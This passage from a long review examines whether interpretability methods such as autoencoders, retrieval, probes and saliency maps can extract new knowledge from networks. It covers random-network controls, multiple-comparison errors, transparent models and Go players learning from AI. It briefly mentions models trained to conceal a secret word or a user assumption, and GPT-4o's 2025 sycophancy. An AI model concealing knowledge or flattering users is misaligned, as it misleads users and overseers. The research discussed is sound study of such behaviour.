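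The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a passage about a dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. These rules help when the researcher can read the text, but they would help less with a discovery, because someone might mistake an invented detail that fits the theme for a new finding. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds that if the tool describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, the description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was representing dogs.

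Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions reveal latent knowledge. They prompted an open model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a blogger's age group, when a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. The activations therefore held information missing from the model's direct answers, and the tool recovered some of it.

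But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, identified writers' native languages far more accurately from the text alone, so asking it would have worked better than looking inside the weaker model. Information that is latent in one model may be easy to get from another.

With more training, accuracy on the historical period of books rose and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Training rewards the tool for whatever helps to rebuild the activation, so it could do very well by repeating the original text word for word, which would explain nothing. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accurate ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

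### Looking up similar texts instead

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) asked whether trained interpretability tools reveal anything that searching their training texts would not. They built HARP, a system that involves no training. Its database holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, with each activation stored alongside the words around it. A language-model agent uses this database to interpret new activations.

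1. It finds the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads the texts they came from.
2. It guesses what the texts have in common, such as music.
3. It averages some of the retrieved activations to get a direction for that theme.
4. It subtracts that direction from the new activation and searches again, which brings out the next theme.

The agent never sees the text that produced the activation. HARP covered 1.9 times as much of the lists of main concepts in a passage as a sparse autoencoder did, and 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle. The comparison also included these tests, the last two of which used models trained to conceal a secret word or an assumption about the user's gender.

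| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Identifying the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest thinking of a trained tool as a "lossy database", a compressed copy of its training examples with some detail lost. When HARP did poorly on summaries of US legislation, they added some legal documents to its database and the results recovered, whereas a trained tool would have needed retraining.

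If a search of the tool's training data can produce the same description, the description may amount to a list of human-written texts that the activation resembles. Researchers who claim to have extracted something new should therefore show that their tool finds something this search does not, besides passing other checks such as a comparison with a randomised network. The search could also be the better way to make the discovery. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to find that an Alzheimer's classifier relied on the length of DNA fragments. Retrieving the fragments with the most similar activations might have shown the same thing, since they would probably have had similar lengths.

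The result counts against the trained tools more than against the idea that models hold new knowledge. HARP still relies on the model's activations to decide which texts are similar. If a model's activations were similar for two groups of texts that nobody had thought to connect, a search would return them together, and the connection could be a discovery even though every text was old.

The title also overstates what the experiments show. HARP used its database to list concepts and to guess secret words. To detect a named concept or the assumed gender, the agent instead wrote pairs of contrasting sentences, ran them through the model and took the difference between the average activations. Those results show that a simple direction can beat a tool that needs much more compute, but they have little to do with retrieval. The concept test may also have favoured HARP, which scored every word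 of a passage and kept the highest score, while the oracle received a single average for the whole passage.

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe their results as a lower bound on what retrieval can do and say they set no upper bound on what trained tools can do. They did not test natural language autoencoders, and the activation oracle still did better than HARP on secret words, although one search closed most of the gap. HARP also can't express concepts that a network stores nonlinearly or computes over several layers, and people may be least likely to have found those concepts already. All four kinds of task had answers in familiar terms, such as music or gender, so the ability to find unfamiliar concepts would not have helped a tool do better. The researchers therefore call for tests that a search could not pass.

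Bazzani and Mossing tested a tool that describes a model's activations, and one of their tests can't be solved just by describing the text. They showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, the tool's description had to reveal whether the misleading mark was the cause. The researchers checked this by removing the mark and asking again. Scores improved early in training and then stopped, and none of the changes they made to the tool raised them substantially. They also cite work in which several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One explanation they offer is that the activations contain little information about what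 the model would have done with a different prompt.

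## Control experiments that test the explanations

Wrong explanations often sound plausible. Researchers can test for this by running the same explanation method on an untrained copy of the network, which has the same layout but random parameters. If the resulting explanation sounds as plausible as the one for the trained network, then plausibility is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

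As with the no-miracles argument, the value of a success depends on how often it would happen anyway. The control measures how often the method gives a convincing explanation for networks that have learned nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hospital's network has learned something real, and that the method gives a convincing explanation for 90% of networks that have. If it also does so for 80% of networks that have learned nothing, a convincing explanation raises the chance to only 22%. If it does so for 5% of them, the chance rises to 82%.

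If a method fails the control, its explanation of the trained network may still be correct, but it can't count as evidence for step 4.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

The best-known early controls tested saliency maps, which draw attribution scores over a picture to highlight the most important pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a trained image classifier and randomised its parameters block by block, from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. At each stage they made a new map for the same picture of a bird.

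| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer | Changed |
| Gradient multiplied by the input, and a related method called integrated gradients | The bird stayed visible, but the signs of the scores no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient | Did not change |

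Multiplying the gradients by the input keeps the bird visible because the product is zero wherever the picture is black, whichever network the gradients come from. For example, suppose a picture has four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −2, 1 and 4, and a random network's are −1, 2, −3 and 2, the products are 0, 0, 1 and 4 for the trained network and 0, 0, −3 and 2 for the random one. Both maps are zero on the left and nonzero on the right, like the picture.

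Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on scrambled labels. It memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on its training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Some explanation methods still highlighted the shape of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. This control is especially relevant to knowledge extraction. If a network were retrained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanation stayed the same, the explanation could not have been showing how scans relate to diagnoses.

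The maps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Edges often fall on the parts of a picture that people consider important, so the maps looked sensible.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. A hospital would therefore have to run the control on its own network and data rather than rely on a method's general reputation.

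### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A separate language model described each feature from the texts that activated it. To score the description, a language model used it to judge whether the words marked in new examples activated the feature.

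In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. A random network gives the same word the same starting numbers each time, so the autoencoder can identify the word afterwards. The structure it finds is real, but it comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

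Some of the descriptions show how misleading the result can be.

| Network | What activated the feature | Gist of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development" | Economic growth, business and progress |
| Random | "tasks" | Tasks, responsibilities and jobs |
| Random | "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" | People or bodies with authority over something |

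The feature for "Stark" responds to a string of letters, but its description makes it sound as if the random network has a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not show. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, features mostly responded to one word or a few. The researchers say that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but they object to using an average readability score as proof of this.

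Language may also be an unusually easy case for random networks, because a rare word often goes with a particular meaning. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not correspond to anything in the input as simple as a rare word. The protein features in *InterPLM* also passed this kind of control. Those studies compared features with facts that experts had recorded independently, which is a harder test than checking whether someone can describe them well.

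### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the directions at random values. Another did the same to the part that decides which features are active. A third let each direction move during training, but only a limited distance from its random start.

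| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rewritten activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because researchers often treat a successful intervention as the best evidence for a feature, and here this test didn't distinguish learned features from partly random ones.

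But these "random" autoencoders still learned something, because each version could train its other parts. In the third version, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which left up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) free to be learned. The experiment shows that high scores don't require a fully learned list of features, but not that the fully trained list was meaningless.

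Korznikov and colleagues got more direct evidence by testing autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the autoencoders found were common. This is discouraging for discovery because an unknown form of an illness might affect only a few patients and appear in the network as a rare feature.

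Other methods separate trained from random networks better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without training a second network. Of 175 features, it found none in random versions of the language models Qwen and Gemma, and 11 in a random Mistral. The choice of measure can also decide the result. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) tested networks that make predictions from tables of data, to see whether a certain interaction between labels appears only after training. On a simple measure, four trained models scored within the range of 12 random copies in every setting, but a normalised measure distinguished trained networks from random ones.

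### A dead salmon and 10,000 useless features

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict what was in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and co-authors, argues that interpretability research has a similar problem.

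The arithmetic is the same for a search through features. Suppose an autoencoder gives the hospital 10,000 features, none of which has anything to do with the illness. If researchers test each one at the 1% level, they should expect

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

apparent finds. If the tests are independent, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Anyone shown only the ten best would see ten impressive results.

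Now suppose that 20 of the 10,000 features are related to the illness, and that the test detects 80% of them. The researchers get 16 real finds and about 100 false ones, so only 14% of their finds are real. Retesting these finds on new patients would leave about 13 real ones and one false one. This is why the Alzheimer's researchers, who chose eleven predictors from 2,478, needed a second group of people.

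A stricter threshold of one in a million (1% divided by 10,000) also works, because it keeps the chance of even one false positive to about 1%. However, a real feature that only just passed the original test would need about 3.6 times as many patients to pass the new one.

Neither remedy helps if the pattern is real but the network didn't learn it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random copies. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

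p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applied this test to probes on two language models, using 100 random copies each time.

| What the probe looked for | Result against the random copies |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | No layer of the trained model was distinguishable from them |
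| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | Only the middle layers were better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | The final layers were clearly better |

In the film-review test, probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing. Probes on a random network can too, presumably because its activations still carry traces of words such as "awful", and the probe itself can learn that these words go with bad reviews. The trained model may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, though not enough to pass the test.

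For the places, the copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers it assigns to each word before any further processing. A probe could account for about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone. Passing them through random layers reduced this figure to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The model had therefore learned something about geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

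Testing thousands of features against random copies again risks false positives. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and reaching one in a million would take about a million copies. It takes less compute to record the best score among all 10,000 features in each copy, and accept a feature from the trained network only if it beats nearly all of those best scores.

### Explanations as estimates

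The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation the way a statistician treats an estimate. Researchers would first choose the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider and a way to measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be what the network predicts for a given patient, or what it would predict if someone changed a particular activation. Researchers would report the error, how uncertain they are about it and which other explanations fit about equally well. They would also say which alternatives they had ruled out, such as a random network, a network with one layer randomised or one trained on shuffled labels.

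Some of these checks require no retraining and only one extra pass through the network, so they are practical even for large models. Researchers still choose the questions, and they can pick ones that favour the explanation they like. Under the proposal, they only have to state their choice.

The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. The same exemption could apply to much knowledge extraction, and Oh defends post-hoc explanation on these grounds. This is reasonable when hypotheses are easy to test. A mathematician can check a formula on a million knots overnight, but a hospital with 116 leads, of which only 16 are real, might need a separate clinical study for each.

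### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a probe that does better on the trained network than on random networks may be reading information that the trained network never uses. Suppose the hospital's network computes one activation equal to a protein level and another equal to the patient's age, but predicts risk from the protein alone. A probe can still read age perfectly. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can pick up information that a model has merely carried along from its input, a result that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses.

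Removing the information to see whether the predictions get worse can also mislead. Suppose the protein level rises with age, with a correlation of 0.8. To stop any linear probe from reading age, researchers must also remove the part of the protein level that age predicts, which leaves only 36% of its variation (again 1 − 0.8²). The network's predictions then get much worse, which wrongly suggests that it was using age. Changing only the age activation would have shown that it wasn't.

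Information that a network encodes but doesn't use can still be useful for knowledge extraction. If a network trained on blood samples encodes a signal of an illness it wasn't trained to detect, a doctor could still learn from that signal. But the network's accuracy isn't evidence of the signal's value, so the usual argument from superhuman performance doesn't apply. Researchers would have to establish that value independently.

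### Two circuits for one function

Several explanations can also fit a single network equally well, even when all of them refer to parts that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = X, B = X, output = A or B

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour when everything else is switched off. Here A and B can each do this alone. The difference appears only when someone sets a unit to a value it wouldn't normally have.

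| Explanation | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns of outputs don't distinguish between the three explanations. Preferring simpler explanations makes things worse, because the two wrong ones are equally simple and both are simpler than the right one. Switching off either unit alone doesn't help, because the output stays the same and a researcher might conclude that neither unit matters.

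Even a small network can have many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a small network trained on "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to map an algorithm onto the network.

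This kind of ambiguity is separate from the problem that several models can fit the same data, and it may do less harm to knowledge extraction. All 85 circuits compute the same function, so someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the inputs gets the same answer from each. The ambiguity is a problem when the supposed discovery is an intermediate step. If one circuit suggests that the hospital's network first estimates inflammation and another suggests kidney damage, a biologist can't use the network's predictions to decide which to investigate.

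### Why false explanations convince people

People usually judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, and the controls show that this can be very weak evidence that it is right. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake a saliency map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine one. A map that outlines a bird seems right because a person would look at the bird too. Méloux and colleagues note that people also want one coherent explanation, so someone who has found a circuit that works has little reason to look for the other 84.

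The statistics blogger Jessica (2023), in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, was sceptical of the field for a related reason. Its technical contributions seemed to her more like an academic exercise than a serious attempt to align people's expectations with what models can do. Her title also describes a problem for knowledge extraction, because doctors can best judge an explanation when they have least to learn from it.

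Judging by plausibility also makes doctors more likely to reject new findings than familiar ones. Suppose that 12 of the hospital's 16 real finds are already familiar to medicine and four are new, and that half of the 100 false finds happen to sound familiar. If doctors accept 90% of the finds that sound familiar and 30% of those that sound strange, they will accept about 72 finds: 60 false ones, 11 real ones that medicine already knew and one real discovery.

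A blind comparison would be a better use of the doctors' judgement. Researchers could mix explanations from the trained network with explanations from random copies and ask the doctors to pick out the real ones. If the doctors can't, their approval of an explanation isn't evidence for it.

### What interventions can rule out

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reply that many of these errors come from methods that only observe a network. Interventions do rule out many explanations. They would show that the hospital's network ignores age and that A isn't the only unit that matters. Each further intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. The account of how a small network adds on a circle is convincing largely because Nanda and colleagues removed and replaced its parts and got the results they predicted.

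Some false explanations still pass these tests. In the example with A and B, the researcher knows which units to change, but a large network may have backup routes that operate only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. An explanation can therefore pass every test on one kind of patient and fail on another.

An intervention can also create the effect it seems to reveal. Makelov and colleagues found in 2023 that changing activations along a chosen direction can activate a pathway the network wasn't using. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, but for a different reason.

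To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers match each step of the algorithm to some part of the activations, swap those activations between two runs and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. If the matching can be complicated enough, it can compute the algorithm itself, even when the network does not. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that such methods can find algorithms even in random networks. Successful interventions therefore need a random-network control as much as probes do.

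A researcher can measure a part's effect correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about its role. Changing one unit may change the predicted risk even if the network's knowledge of the illness isn't located in that unit.

### The case for optimism

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to critics who doubt that anyone can understand large networks. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, similarly argue that the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every parameter and activation.

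Easy access to a model's internals helps researchers run controls. A machine-learning researcher can make 100 copies of a network with random connections in an afternoon, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. But this access also makes false findings more likely, because more measurements create more chances for a coincidence.

Potts also answers the complaint that interpretability has produced nothing useful by listing cases where studying networks led to better ones, including a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier. These engineering gains are better evidence that explanations can be accurate than that explanations teach people about the world. He mentions in passing that interpretability is opening up research in linguistics and cognitive science, which is closer to knowledge extraction.

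Potts sees no success story for interpretability in safety yet. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit that caused it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on testing its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

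In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He claimed that people can understand most individual neurons without a second network such as a sparse autoencoder. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that the evidence for arbitrary mixtures was largely a misreading.

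His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still hard to interpret, which suggests that his method doesn't rate every neuron as interpretable.

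A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron as two units, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. About 90% of these units had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model with weaker tools. He explains that many neurons that seem to mix meanings began with one meaning and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

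Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis. He warns that the percentages are only a rough guide and depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job. The figures for language models also need a comparison with random networks, since Heap and colleagues found that random transformers contain many features that respond cleanly to one word.

Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

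If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce, which would help with step 4 but less with finding new knowledge. People can call a neuron legible only when they recognise what it responds to, as with the Titanic neuron he describes. A concept that people lack would more likely be among the 2% to 4% of neurons that nobody has explained, or in the way that familiar neurons combine.

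Those combinations may be large. In a companion paper, Goodfire kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the selected parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each word. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of one prediction would be much longer for the largest model.

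## Comparison with other ways of getting the same knowledge

Examining a network's internals is slow, and the findings need many checks before anyone can trust them. The hospital has options that take less work. It could train a model simple enough for doctors to read, study how its existing network responds to different patients, or ask an AI system to investigate the illness and write up what it finds.

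### Building a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin begins her case for transparent models by arguing that people could replace a black box with any explanation that always matched it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, so a user can't fully trust it in any particular case.

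An explanation can also match the predictions well and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record, and said COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. The linear model could have used race to make up for what it got wrong about age and criminal record.

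For knowledge extraction, though, the best possible result is an explanation that makes the network unnecessary. Lemos and colleagues could discard their network once they had Newton's formula, but they had used the network to find it. The dilemma counts against extraction only if researchers would have found the same pattern with a transparent model.

Rudin suspects that a transparent model could often find and use the patterns that help a black box to predict. Scientists who struggle to build transparent models may come to believe that only black boxes can uncover these "hidden patterns". Few people test this, because most users of machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote. The work on the knot theorem fits this complaint, because a far smaller network later did as well as DeepMind's.

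Rudin's main comparison uses records from Broward County, Florida. A program called CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other list does better by this measure, and it took less than a minute to find this one:

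1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. But this is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is a black box because its owner keeps it a trade secret, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if published. Better evidence comes from studies Rudin cites in which standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about as well as transparent ones. The list also fails at step 3, since it was already well known that young men and people with long records are arrested more often.

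Two other comparisons involve something closer to learning. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using data that included cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. In the end, the most accurate models were simple. In a 2018 credit-scoring challenge, the organisers asked teams to train a model and explain it. One team entered a two-layer additive model that people could follow, rather than a black box, and its accuracy was competitive.

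All of these examples use tables whose columns already mean something, and Rudin's claim is strongest for data of that kind. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, though she thinks designers can build in some transparency without losing accuracy. But a 2018 bird classifier that compared parts of each picture with typical parts from its training examples was right about 80% of the time, while the best ordinary network reached 89%. Nobody has built a transparent model that competes with large language models. In chess, the version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero evaluated positions with terms that people had written, and its developers have since replaced those terms with a neural network.

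The limitation matters for discovery because a transparent model can combine only the columns people give it. Before a network distinguished men's eyes from women's, researchers had little reason to count the branches of the blood vessels, so no rule list could have included them. Rudin accepts using black boxes during research to find out how accurate a model could be. The hospital could do this by training both kinds of model. If the transparent model did as well as the network, doctors could study the transparent one. If the network did much better, it might have found something the columns leave out, and trying to interpret it would be worth the effort.

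A readable model can still be wrong about the world, as the pneumonia model was about asthma. Its advantage is at step 4, because it has no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

### Constraining a model while building it

Rudin's models are mostly small. Scientists also build larger models, fixing some of the structure beforehand. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl set out a programme for constraining, building and interpreting models.

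Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, used a fruit fly's wiring to constrain a model of its vision. The model connected a map of the wiring in an adult fly's brain to a model of its eye. Inside the brain model, training could adjust only the strength of the connections and the thresholds of the neurons. The model learned to distinguish colours and shapes and to compare quantities. Sales-Pardo then replaced the fly's wiring with randomised versions. The fly's wiring was more accurate than random versions with the same total amount of wiring, but random versions that could use more wiring did better.

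Each unit in this model stands for a known neuron, so researchers don't have to guess what it represents. They can investigate the fly by changing the model's wiring and observing how this affects the model's vision, but they still need to check the results in real flies.

Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic behaviour isn't a sufficient check. They connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The resulting model was biologically meaningless, but it walked very much like a fly because the trained network could make up for the wrong brain. A constraint therefore protects against this only if the unconstrained parts can't produce the behaviour by themselves, which the comparison with random wiring helps to test.

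Another approach is to have a language model write the scientific model as an explicit program. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does this and also chooses which experiments to run, because passive observation usually isn't enough to determine a hidden mechanism, as with the two nearly identical proteins.

*Unsatz* (2026) tested nine language models on simulated worlds with unknown rules. Each model bought experiments, then wrote a program to predict the outcomes of new ones. Of the 64 worlds without randomness, a GPT model solved 39 and a Claude model 31. Older methods, including neural networks, solved 14 between them. This is strong evidence that people can sometimes get a readable model without first training an unreadable one.

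Most of the failures occurred because the agent didn't come up with the right equations. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, it had already collected enough data. When the researchers fitted the true program's coefficients to that data, the program passed the hidden tests. The agents also tended to choose revisions by how well they fitted past data rather than how well they predicted new data.

*Unsatz* also tested whether a correct program helped an agent with a second world.

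| Agent | Second world shares the mechanism | Second world lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a correct program for the first world | 15 of 42 solved | 2 of 42 solved |
| Has no correct program | 5 of 64 solved | 1 of 64 solved |

A correct program raised the success rate from 8% to 36% when the mechanism carried over, and made little difference when it didn't. This is the kind of reuse that Posner and colleagues want from scientific models. The worlds are a favourable case, however, because their designers made each one from a program, whereas any program that describes an illness may be too long for anyone to read.

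### What Go players learned by watching

The hospital could also keep its network closed and study what it does. Go players have tried this on a large scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, covering up to the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's own choice:

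quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move has a quality of 97%. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

Players also began new sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. These new moves improved more than other moves. The table gives average move quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game.

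| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. New moves had been noticeably worse than the rest and became almost as good. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

The timing suggests that AI caused the improvement, and a natural experiment supports this. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army players may differ in other ways, such as how much time they have to practise, but the comparison is better evidence than the timing alone. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

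Professional Go players learned from the programs by studying their moves, continuations and estimates of who was winning, without needing to examine the networks' internals. The Go evidence also comes from real games across a whole profession, whereas the grandmaster study tested four players on puzzles.

### Understanding or memory

The players might still have improved merely by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues ran five tests of that explanation.

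1. They looked only at moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total. Quality rose for these too.
2. They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, but quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
3. They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. Quality rose there as well.
4. They looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Players were still leaving known sequences earlier than before.
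5. They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before the change, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they don't rule out other kinds of copying. A player could have copied a move from another program, or copied KataGo's second choice, and the move would still count as differing from KataGo's. Professionals also memorise standard sequences for a single corner, which they can play even when the whole-board position is new. The 600,000 added moves amount to about 10,000 games at 60 moves each, probably a small part of what professionals have studied.

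The Go teacher Ashe Nuñez is more sceptical. In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, Nuñez reports from a reanalysis of the data that players improved only before move 60, when they can imitate memorised AI play, and not in the middle of the game, where most games are decided. Nuñez would want to see players keep up their higher standard after their preparation runs out before accepting that human play had really changed.

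The two analyses are compatible, because Shin and colleagues did not look past move 60. Players improved at moves 21 to 50 in positions they had probably never seen, which suggests that they learned more than fixed sequences. But if they had acquired a general understanding of Go, some of the improvement should have lasted beyond the opening. Another explanation, from a commenter on Nuñez's essay, is that the AI ideas people can use most easily are about the opening. Later moves may depend more on calculation, which watching a program doesn't improve.

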